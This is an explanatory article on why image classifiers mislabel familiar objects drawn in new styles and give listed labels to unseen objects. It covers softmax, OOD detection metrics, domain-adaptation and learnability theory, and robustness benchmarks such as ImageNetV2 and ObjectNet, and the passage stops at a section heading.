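# How image classifiers fail on new styles and unseen classes of object

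## How a classifier with a fixed list of labels handles unfamiliar pictures

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large numbers of labelled examples, such as photographs marked "mug" or "bowl". They can be very accurate on new photographs from the same source, but outside the laboratory they also receive pictures unlike anything in the training set, which can lead to two kinds of error. A classifier can mislabel an object that is on its list but looks different from the training photographs, such as a mug drawn as a cartoon. It can also receive an object that is not on the list, such as a teacup, and return the closest label available. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier whose users upload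 selfies, which it may label as a dish.

The same calculation produces both errors, but they need different corrections. The classifier should label the cartoon "mug" and give the teacup no label from its list.

### From picture to probabilities

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, commonly 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers in all. The network's layers transform these into a much shorter list, often a few hundred or a few thousand numbers long, which researchers call the picture's features. Training shapes the features so that they tend to be similar for pictures with the same label, and nobody assigns them a meaning by hand. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier as two parts, a feature extractor and a prediction head.

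The head usually does something simple. For each label it has one weight per feature. It multiplies every feature by its weight and adds up the products, and the total is that label's raw score, or logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. To turn them into probabilities, the network applies a formula called softmax. With n labels and logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of label k is

p(k) = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

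The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to one. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct label on each example. Every training example has a correct label on the list, so the network is never trained to withhold one.

The denominator sums over only the listed labels, so it leaves no probability for "none of these". *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) makes explicit in its notation that softmax gives the probability of a class given the picture *and given that the picture belongs to one of the known classes*. That condition is false for a teacup, but the formula still returns an answer. With three labels, the highest probability is always at least one third.

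Softmax also discards part of the information in the logits. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels in the normalisation. Logits of 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5 therefore give exactly the same probabilities as −6.0, −9.0 and −9.5, and a picture with very low logits for every label can still get a high probability for one of them. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) rejects the fix of refusing any answer with a low probability, because the normalisation keeps the probability from falling as pictures move away from the known data.

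One option is to add an "other" class to the list. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, accept that such a class helps with uninteresting things that a developer can collect in advance, but no training set can hold examples of every unknown object. Another option is to drop the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. A sigmoid function converts each logit into a separate number between zero and one, so all of them can be low at once. *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) uses this method on radio signals and treats a signal as unknown when no label's number exceeds a threshold. The network can then answer "none of these", but it may not do so when it should, since a logit of 4.0 for the wrong label still becomes 0.98.

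### A mug, a cartoon mug and a teacup

Suppose a classifier has three labels: mug, bowl and teapot. The logits below are invented, but the probabilities follow from them by the softmax formula.

| Picture | Logits (mug, bowl, teapot) | Probabilities | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of an ordinary mug | 6.0, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.985, 0.011, 0.004 | Mug, correct |
| Cartoon mug | 2.5, 1.5, 1.0 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 | Mug, correct |
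| Photograph of a teacup | 4.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.93, 0.05, 0.03 | Mug, wrong |

The cartoon lacks the shading and glaze of a photograph, so its logit for "mug" drops from 6.0 to 2.5. The answer survives, with less to spare. A slightly odder drawing with a mug logit of 1.4 would have come out as a bowl. The teacup has a handle, a rim and a ceramic shine, much of what separated mugs from bowls and teapots in training, and so it scores well as a mug. (Whether a teacup is a kind of mug is partly a question about words; here the labellers have decided that it is not.)

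The classifier is thus more confident in its wrong answer about the teacup than in its right answer about the cartoon. A rule that discards answers with confidence below 0.7 would discard the cartoon and keep the teacup. A threshold of 0.6 would keep both and 0.95 would discard both, but no threshold would keep only the cartoon.

Real networks do assign labels from their fixed list to unfamiliar pictures. Bendale and Boult show a photograph of rocks that a network labelled "baseball" and a fish that it labelled "hammerhead shark". They report that only a small fraction of unknown objects get low probabilities for every class. They also discuss "fooling" images, which are artificial pictures built to score highly for some class. Lowering the other classes' scores is enough to raise the winning class's probability, because it shrinks the denominator.

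### Labels written in words

The classifier above learned its three labels during training, and adding a fourth would mean training it again. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in January 2021, lets the user supply the labels when classifying a picture. It has two networks, one for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of several hundred numbers. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, so that a picture and its own caption would produce similar lists and a picture and another picture's caption would not. The user writes the candidate labels as phrases, such as "a photo of a mug" and "a photo of a bowl". The text network converts each phrase into numbers, and the program picks the phrase whose numbers best match the picture's. The user can add "a photo of a teacup" without retraining the model. But CLIP can only choose among the phrases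 it is given, so if those cover only mug, bowl and teapot, it still gives a picture of a teacup the closest of those three labels.

### Two kinds of shift

Two quantities describe a data source. P(x) is how often each kind of picture x turns up, and P(y|x) is the probability that label y is correct for picture x. Distribution shift is any difference in either quantity between the training data and the pictures a model is used on.

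Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, P(y|x), stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input.) Cartoons of mugs were rare or absent in training and are now common, but the right label for a mug is still "mug". Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, illustrate this shift with training photographs of dogs in front of grass and a test photograph of a dog wearing a raincoat against a dark background.

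Semantic shift occurs when a classifier is shown pictures whose correct label is not on its list. The same survey gives the example of a fox shown to a classifier for cats and dogs. Researchers agree on this idea but express it with different formulas. Tamang and colleagues write it as a change in P(y|x). Yang and colleagues write it as a change in P(y), the overall frequency of each label, because "teacup" had probability zero in training and has more than zero now. Both formulas have problems. P(y) also changes when a shop starts to stock more bowls, even though no class is new, and P(y|x) is hard to define for teacups when the training data contain none. Researchers also disagree about P(x). Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, take it to stay roughly constant under semantic shift. Yang and colleagues point out that new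 labels bring new pictures with them, which is surely the better description of the teacup case.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new categories and changes in appearance as independent shifts, which can occur separately or together. A bicycle is a new category for a system that has no bicycle label, while nightfall changes how familiar categories look. A cartoon teacup would involve both shifts for a system trained only on photographs and with no teacup label.

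"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) is a more confusing term because authors use it for both failures. Tamang and colleagues apply it to both kinds of shift. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) does the same in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, where even a dog of a breed missing from the training set can count as OOD. Most research on detecting OOD pictures uses the term only for new classes. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used set of detection tests, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) say explicitly that a blurry dog is still in-distribution because its label is on the list. But they also use the phrase "OOD generalization" for classifying that blurry dog correctly.

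Which pictures count as OOD depends on a choice about what the system should do. Yang and colleagues suggest that OOD pictures are those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". An ordinary photo app should label the cartoon mug and leave the teacup unlabeled. A medical classifier might reasonably decline to label any picture that differs from its training images, including one of a familiar condition photographed in an unfamiliar way.

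### The standard datasets, and what counts as near

Most of the experiments use pictures from ImageNet or the CIFAR datasets. ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) describes how ImageNet's makers took the classes from WordNet, a database of English word senses, searched the web for each class's keywords, and had people check the results. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck, and 50,000 training images, each 32 pixels square. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes.

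Researchers imitate unseen classes by training a classifier on one dataset and then showing it pictures from another, after removing classes that overlap. Bitterwolf and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a picture is out-of-distribution (OOD) only if no object from the known classes appears anywhere in it, even in the background.

Researchers call unseen classes near-OOD if they resemble the known classes and far-OOD if they do not. A teacup is near-OOD for the mug classifier but far-OOD for a classifier of dog breeds. Zhang and colleagues tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 using CIFAR-100 as near-OOD, because both datasets show everyday objects, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far-OOD.

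Almost everything resembles one of ImageNet's 1,000 assorted classes, so Zhang and colleagues gave up on sorting test sets by meaning. They called a test set "near" if existing detectors did badly on it and "far" if they did well. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still follows that split. Near-OOD pictures are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet partly by definition, whereas on CIFAR this is an empirical finding. The earlier *OpenOOD* (2022) drew the line differently, counting pictures as near if only their classes were new and as far if their style was also obviously different. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues conclude that the terms are not well defined, because there is no measure of nearness that does not depend on the model.

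An unfamiliar feature that resembles familiar ones can be easier to detect than one that does not. Anthony and colleagues tested detectors on a skin-lesion classifier, using photographs with ink marks that were absent from its training images. One common detector did much better on red ink, which resembles the lesions, than on black ink, which does not.

### Scoring a detector

An OOD detector gives each picture a score and flags it as unfamiliar when the score passes a threshold. One of the simplest scores is 1 minus the top softmax probability. For example, again with invented numbers, four pictures of objects on the list might score 0.015 (the photographed mug), 0.05, 0.10 and 0.37 (the cartoon mug), while three pictures of objects not on the list score 0.07 (the teacup), 0.45 and 0.60.

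The most common measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. This example has twelve such pairs. The teacup scores higher than two of the four familiar pictures, and the other two unfamiliar pictures score higher than all four, so ten of the twelve pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. If a researcher changes the definition of "OOD" so that the cartoon mug counts as unfamiliar, the same detector ranks eleven of twelve pairs correctly on the same pictures, and the AUROC rises to 0.92.

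FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of unfamiliar pictures that the detector accepts at the single threshold where it accepts 95% of familiar ones. A lower value is better. With four familiar pictures, again including the cartoon, reaching 95% means accepting all four, so the threshold has to be above 0.37. The teacup's score is below that threshold, so the detector accepts it too, and FPR@95 is one in three.

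Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, warn that papers compute this figure in two incompatible ways. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the method just described. Other authors set the threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pictures and count false alarms among the familiar ones. On the seven scores above, this second method gives one half instead of one third.

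A detector can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold a system uses. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran a detector called ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Its AUROC was 0.90, but with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures, it also accepted 51% of the house numbers. At the same threshold it accepted only 4% of pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet whose everyday objects are supposed to be more like CIFAR-10's and so harder to reject. A second detector, SNGP, running on its own network, accepted 14% of the Tiny ImageNet pictures and 5% of the house numbers, which is the expected order.

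## What theory proves about shifted data and unseen classes

Test results like these hold for particular networks and datasets, while a theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including pictures nobody has collected yet. Its practical value depends on whether real pictures meet those assumptions.

### A bound on error in a new domain

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on photographs (the source domain) and wants to use it on cartoons (the target domain). The developer has many cartoons but no labels for them. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error to expect. Apart from a term for sampling error, it is

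target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The quantity d measures the distance between the domains, and it depends on the kind of classifier in use. Any two rules that the classifier could have learned disagree on some fraction of photographs and some fraction of cartoons. The largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs of rules, is ½d. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, on photographs plus cartoons, that any single rule can achieve.

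The proof compares the trained classifier, h, with the best joint rule, h*. If h mislabels a cartoon, then either h* mislabels it too or the two disagree, so h's error rate on cartoons is at most h*'s error rate plus their disagreement rate. Their disagreement rate on cartoons is at most ½d higher than on photographs. On photographs, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s error rates on cartoons and photographs.

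The theorem assumes two labels, independent random samples and a class of rules with finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. It allows the correct labels to differ between domains, but then no rule does well on both and λ is large. The same reasoning extends to longer lists of labels and to unseen classes, but the guarantee is then weak. If 30% of the new pictures show teacups and every rule must choose from a list without teacups, λ is at least 0.3.

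The bound is usually too loose to forecast a classifier's error. Nobody can measure λ without labels from the new domain, and the distance is often as large as it can be. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that the bound is always vacuous when the rules can tell the two domains apart perfectly. Two rules that agree on every photograph and disagree on every cartoon make ½d equal to 1, so the bound allows an error of 100% or more, even if the classifier labels every cartoon correctly.

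The sampling term is also a problem. It equals 4√[(2v·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m], where v is the VC dimension, m is the number of unlabelled pictures from each domain and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. If v is 1,000, m is a million and δ is 0.05, this term alone is 0.68. For common types of neural network, v grows faster than the number of weights, which is often in the millions.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, listed 25 published bounds of this general kind and found that none had been fully computed in its original paper. They computed four bounds themselves, on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, under favourable conditions in which every kind of picture in the target domain also occurred in the source and none was more than about 11 times as common in the target. All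 four bounds came out above 1, too high to be informative. Some became informative once the researchers used part of the training data to set the starting point of the calculation. But the improved guarantees cover the average error of many random variations on the trained network, and do not guarantee anything about the network itself. They also require the source to include every kind of picture found in the target, a condition that a cartoon mug violates if the training set held only photographs.

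Rosenfeld and Garg obtained a tighter bound by looking at one trained classifier instead of all pairs of rules. They train a second model, a critic, to agree with the classifier on source pictures and disagree with it on target pictures. The critic's gap is how much more often it disagrees with the classifier on target pictures than on source pictures. If this gap is at least as large as the one the true labels would give, the target error is at most the source error plus the critic's gap. In their tests on image datasets this held almost every time, even where accuracy fell by as much as 70%. However, the condition is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error, so a developer without labels has to assume it holds. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found that even with unlimited data, the usual training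 formulas can produce a critic that disagrees less than it could, which makes the bound too low. Their replacement formula gave a larger gap in almost 80% of the cases they tried.

### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. It proves that for almost any input, multiplying all of the input's numbers by a large enough factor brings the probability the network gives its top answer as close to 1 as one likes.

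This happens because a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input. As the factor α grows, the input moves outward in a straight line and eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. Suppose there are two labels, with logits 0.02α + 1 and 0.01α + 3. At α = 100 the logits are 3 and 4, and the second label has probability 0.73. At α = 1,000 they are 21 and 13, and the first label has probability 0.9997. The gap keeps widening as α grows, even though the training data contained no inputs that far out.

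The theorem assumes only that no two labels share exactly the same weights in any region, which is almost certain in a normally trained network. A confidence threshold does not catch these inputs far from the training data, because their confidence is as high as it can be. Hein and colleagues also show that the problem comes from the architecture, since radial basis function networks do not have it. In those networks, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from stored training examples. Every logit therefore approaches zero far from all the examples, and the probabilities become nearly equal.

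Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between fixed limits, usually 0 and 1. They could still construct noise images that received high confidence. A photographed teacup is a different problem, because it lies close to the training photographs of mugs. A radial basis function network could make the same mistake, because nearby mugs could supply most of the teacup's score.

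### When to refuse an answer

C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* gives the classic rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for a refusal, with c between 0 and 1. If the most probable label has probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the classifier should answer when p is at least 1 − c and otherwise refuse. With c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. No other rule has a lower average penalty if the probabilities are correct and the true class is one of the classifier's labels.

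The teacup breaks the second condition. Its probability for "mug" was 0.93, so the classifier answers. But if half of all pictures that look like this one show teacups, the chance that "mug" is right is 0.93 × 0.5, or about 0.47. The average loss from answering is then 0.53, over five times the loss from refusing. The classifier should instead compare the threshold with p multiplied by the probability that the picture shows a known class, but softmax does not provide that probability.

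Being unsure which known label fits an image, as with the cartoon mug, is different from being unsure whether any of them fits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction central to its criticism of the field.

In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Walter Scheirer and colleagues define "open space" as the part of feature space far from any training example, and they penalise a classifier for assigning known labels there. The open space risk of the label "mug" is the fraction of the volume labelled "mug" that lies in open space. They train the classifier to minimise a weighted sum of this risk and the ordinary error.

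Suppose there are only two features, and the training mugs fill a circle of radius 1 inside a circle of radius 10. A straight boundary through the centre of the larger circle, with all the mugs on one side, labels every training mug correctly. It also gives the "mug" label to half the larger circle, an area of 50π. Open space makes up 49π of that area, so the risk is 0.98. A circular boundary of radius 1.1 around the mugs also labels them all correctly, but its risk is 0.17.

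Measuring risk by volume assumes that novelty is spread evenly through the space. A teacup whose features fall inside the circle of mugs does not raise the measured risk. Volume is also a poor measure when there are many features. With 1,000 features, widening a ball by 10% multiplies its volume by about 10⁴¹, so even a tight boundary encloses almost entirely open space.

### Why no detector is best for every novelty

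Let p_in(x) be how often picture x occurs in familiar data, and p_out(x) how often it occurs in some kind of novel data. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that the best possible score for detecting that kind of novelty is the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x). Flagging a group of pictures produces false alarms in proportion to p_in and catches novel pictures in proportion to p_out. A developer with a fixed limit on false alarms should therefore flag the pictures with the highest ratio first, because they give the most detections per false alarm.

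The trouble is that p_out differs from one novelty to the next. Suppose all pictures fall into three regions of feature space, in these shares:

| Region | Familiar data | Novelty A | A ÷ familiar | Novelty B | B ÷ familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.50 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

The best detector for novelty A ranks region 3 as most suspicious, then 2, then 1. The best detector for B uses the opposite order. Counting ties as half, A's detector has an AUROC of 0.785 on A but 0.395 on B, which is worse than guessing. B's detector scores 0.605 on B and 0.215 on A. If the developer expects A and B equally often, the order 3, 1, 2 has the best average AUROC. It scores 0.715 on A and 0.505 on B, so it is worse on each novelty than the detector made for it. The familiar data are identical in both cases, so no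 amount of training on them can show which order to use.

The argument does not rule out a detector that works well on many novelties. In a region where familiar pictures almost never fall, p_in is close to zero, so the ratio is high for any novelty that falls there. The conflict arises in regions where both familiar and unfamiliar pictures fall, and a picture of an unfamiliar object such as a teacup is more likely to fall in one than a picture of static.

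Real networks show the same conflict. When Li and colleagues kept only 32 combinations of a network's features, chosen for one unfamiliar dataset, detection improved on that dataset and got worse on two others. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted linear detectors to the features of networks trained on CIFAR-100. The average AUROC was 0.95 on new pictures from the unfamiliar dataset used for fitting. It fell to 0.75 when they fitted the detectors on other unfamiliar datasets, below the 0.81 of a simple score that used no unfamiliar pictures. On ImageNet, fitting on other datasets helped a little, raising the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.92, but testing on the dataset used for fitting would have overstated it as 0.99.

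When p_out is unknown, a popular approach is to estimate p_in alone and flag pictures with low likelihood. This gives the best ranking if p_out is constant, meaning that novel pictures are spread evenly over the space. But whether they are spread evenly depends on how one measures the space. Suppose region 1 is ten units wide, region 2 two units and region 3 one unit. The density of familiar pictures per unit is then 0.05, 0.15 and 0.20, so a likelihood detector ranks region 1 as the most suspicious, although half of all familiar pictures fall there. Stretching or squeezing the axis can reverse that order without changing the pictures. It doesn't affect the ratio of p_in to p_out, because both densities change by the same factor at each point.

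Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath show in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) that no method can guarantee better than chance detection without an assumption about which novelties matter. For any detector, there could be a novelty made up of exactly the pictures it scores as most familiar. They also argue that small errors in estimating the density of familiar pictures can ruin detection even if familiar and unfamiliar pictures do not overlap. They consider such errors a more plausible explanation than overlap for experiments in which generative models gave unfamiliar pictures the higher likelihood.

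### When detection can be learned

A developer might accept an imperfect detector if it at least became as good as possible with more training data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, asked when this happens. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, approaches the lowest error that its class of rules allows as the examples accumulate. It must do so for every permitted pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. (The question also matters for class-incremental learning, since another theorem makes good detection a requirement for it.)

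If every pair is permitted, detection is not learnable for any class of rules that offers a real choice. Overlap is one reason. Region 3 above contains 20% of familiar pictures and 70% of novelty A. If 10% of incoming pictures are novel, familiar pictures in this region make up 18% of everything that comes in and novel ones 7%, so the detector should accept pictures that fall there. If half are novel, the figures are 10% and 35%, and the detector should flag those pictures instead. The training set is the same in both cases, so the detector cannot learn from it which to do. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, note that overlap need not prevent learning if the developer knows the share of novelty in advance.

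Even when familiar and novel classes don't overlap, learning to tell them apart can be impossible. Any finite set of mug photographs leaves gaps between the examples, and the training set could look the same whether those gaps contain more mugs or teacups. A detector that flags everything in the gaps as novel may reject many mugs, while one that accepts everything there may let in every teacup. Fang and colleagues proved that learning fails in this setting for rules of finite VC dimension that can accept infinitely many different inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri removed the restriction on the rules, showing that for any learning method there is a case without overlap in which the expected error is at least α(1 − α), where α is the share of novel pictures. With equal numbers of familiar and novel pictures, this minimum is 25%.

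Fang and colleagues also proved that, without overlap, a large enough network can learn to detect novelty if there are only finitely many possible inputs. Digital pictures meet this condition, but for pictures made of 150,000 numbers with 256 possible values each, the count of possible pictures has more than 360,000 digits. A guarantee that depends on covering them is therefore of no practical use.

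Other assumptions are more informative. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of guarantee. Under the weaker one, the method eventually reaches the desired accuracy, but nobody can say beforehand how many examples it will need. Under the stronger one, the same number of examples is enough for every permitted case.

| Assumption about familiar and novel data | Eventually accurate? | Number of examples known beforehand? |
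|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known minimum size | Yes | If familiar data lie within a known diameter |
| No overlap, and either density is smooth to a known degree | Yes | If familiar data lie within a known diameter |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | Not with two or more dimensions | Not with two or more dimensions |
| The same, and familiar data have a density | Yes | Not with two or more dimensions |

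The simplest method relies on a gap between familiar and novel pictures. If every novel picture is more than a distance τ away from every familiar one, the detector can accept everything within τ of a training example. It then never accepts a novel picture, and it covers more of the familiar region as training examples are added. Smoothness has a similar effect, because a smooth density cannot jump from zero to a high value. If the density of novel pictures is zero throughout the familiar region, it must stay low just outside, so most novel pictures lie some distance away.

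This fits far-OOD detection quite well, and Fang and colleagues show that a detector based on nearest neighbours is sound in that setting. They call the theory of near-OOD detection an open question. The smoothness result covers some near-OOD cases, but nobody knows how smooth the distributions of mugs and teacups are. The number of examples needed can also be enormous, since covering a region ten times as wide as τ takes roughly 10 balls in one dimension and 10²⁰ in twenty.

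Network features have fewer effective dimensions than pixels, but training can remove the differences between seen and unseen classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily, and a common detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of 0.537. Training did not require the network to learn what separates dogs from cats, because none of its labels depended on it.

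Unlabelled pictures collected during use do not reliably reveal unseen classes either. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers detectors that use such pictures to reset their own thresholds. Suppose the old threshold flagged 5% of familiar pictures, and 10% of incoming pictures are now novel, with scores distributed exactly like those of that oddest 5%. The share above the old threshold rises to 14.5%. The same rise would occur if nothing were novel and the familiar pictures had become odder. A detector that must keep false alarms at 5% in that harmless case can flag only 5% of incoming pictures. Because the scores are distributed identically in both cases, it also flags only 5% when the novelty is real, and so catches only about a third of the novel pictures.

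## Accuracy on known objects in new photographs and styles

The theoretical bounds are too loose to predict how much accuracy a real classifier loses on new pictures, so researchers measure the loss directly. They collect new pictures of ImageNet's classes and test existing ImageNet networks on them. Accuracy here means the share of pictures for which the network's top label is correct.

### Repeating ImageNet's own procedure

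In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to build a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, as similar to the first as possible. They searched the photo site Flickr, as ImageNet's makers had done, for pictures uploaded in a similar period. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at 48 candidates at a time and ticked those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. The researchers then drew ten pictures per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test set, and removed wrong labels by hand.

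"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" reports that every network tested was less accurate on 10,000 new photographs than on the original ImageNet validation set, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best network, from 2018, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Recht and colleagues conclude that overfitting to the old test set is an unlikely cause of the drop in accuracy. Researchers had spent most of a decade choosing designs by their scores on the same pictures, so recent networks might have been good at those pictures and little else. If so, progress on the old set should have brought less progress on the new one, but each extra point on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. They can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every network's score on the new set by the same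 amount.

The choice of pictures mattered much more. The researchers made two other test sets from the same pool of candidates, also with correct labels. Average accuracy on the matched set was 11.8 points below the original, but it was only 3.2 points below on pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and 2.1 points above on the ten most-selected pictures per class.

But Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced a flaw in the matching to the small number of workers per picture. A picture that only 60% of all workers would tick has about a one-in-six chance of getting at least eight ticks out of ten. The Flickr pool contained many unclear pictures like this, while ImageNet's makers had already thrown out most of theirs. A new picture with eight ticks was therefore more likely to have got them by chance than an old one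 with eight ticks.

Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to new workers, 40 per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder to label. After correcting for this, they estimate that 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop they studied remain unexplained. Most of the drop came from how the researchers had picked the pictures, rather than from a failure to generalise.

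### Household objects in unusual positions

Unlike ImageNetV2, which was meant to match the original ImageNet test set, *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) deliberately changed the background, the rotation of the object and the camera angle. For this dataset, 5,982 Mechanical Turk workers photographed objects in their own homes. A phone app specified the object, one of four kinds of room and one of three camera angles. It also drew a box on the screen, in one of 50 rotations, for the worker to line the object up with. The app chose these conditions at random, so a chair might be photographed on its side in a bathroom. Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs, covering 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

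On those 113 classes, six networks released between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's pictures of the same classes. ResNet-152, a 152-layer network from 2016, recognised 60–80% of the plungers and drills but under 5% of the plates and pitchers. In a pilot study, seven people who listed the objects in each scene were right about 95% of the time.

Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the three conditions they varied. ResNet-152's accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for camera angle. These gaps are probably too large, because the researchers ranked the settings separately for each class after seeing the results. Each class has about 160 pictures spread over 50 requested rotations, or about three per rotation, so some rotations will look easy by luck.

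Clutter is another possible cause. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argues that ImageNet photographs usually show one object close up, while many of ObjectNet's show several. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures from the shared classes. Networks shown only the contents of the box scored 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole picture, and accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. However, his whole-picture scores were lower than the published ones, and the gain over the published scores was only about 10 points. Borji also found some wrong labels, and objects that people struggle to recognise. Even on generous assumptions, a gap of at least 15 points remains between ObjectNet and ImageNet, so cropping recovers only part of the loss.

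Training on a few of the new pictures did not close the gap either. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet pictures from the shared classes, and accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class and to 50% with 64. They left the earlier layers unchanged, so the network still used the features it had learned from ImageNet, which apparently do not separate household objects well when the objects lie at odd angles.

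### Sketches, paintings and toys

ImageNet's makers told their workers to reject drawings and paintings, so a network trained on ImageNet learns from very few of them. Two test sets measure how much this affects accuracy.

In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) made ImageNet-Sketch by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the name of each of the 1,000 classes, limited to black-and-white results. They took 100 results per class and deleted irrelevant ones by hand, aiming to keep 50. Where fewer remained, they added flipped and rotated copies to make up the number. AlexNet labelled 12% of the sketches correctly, and misclassified one Afghan hound as a mop with 74% confidence. In Recht and colleagues' tests, it labelled 56.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

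Wang and colleagues tested only AlexNet and modified versions of it. Their own modification penalises the network when small patches of a picture are enough to predict the label. It raised accuracy to 13%, and the best version, which also used altered copies of the training pictures, reached 15%. These are small gains on a very low score, and they are weak evidence about the stronger networks that already existed in 2019.

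ImageNet-R, introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), covers more styles, including paintings, sculptures, cartoons and embroidery. It has 30,000 pictures from 200 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that many researchers use for comparison, classifies 36.1% of them correctly, according to *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021). Training on artificially altered photographs helps somewhat. Using all three versions of DeepAugment, an alteration technique also introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, gave an accuracy of 44.0% on ImageNet-R, compared with 92.6% on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes.

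### Photographs chosen because a network got them wrong

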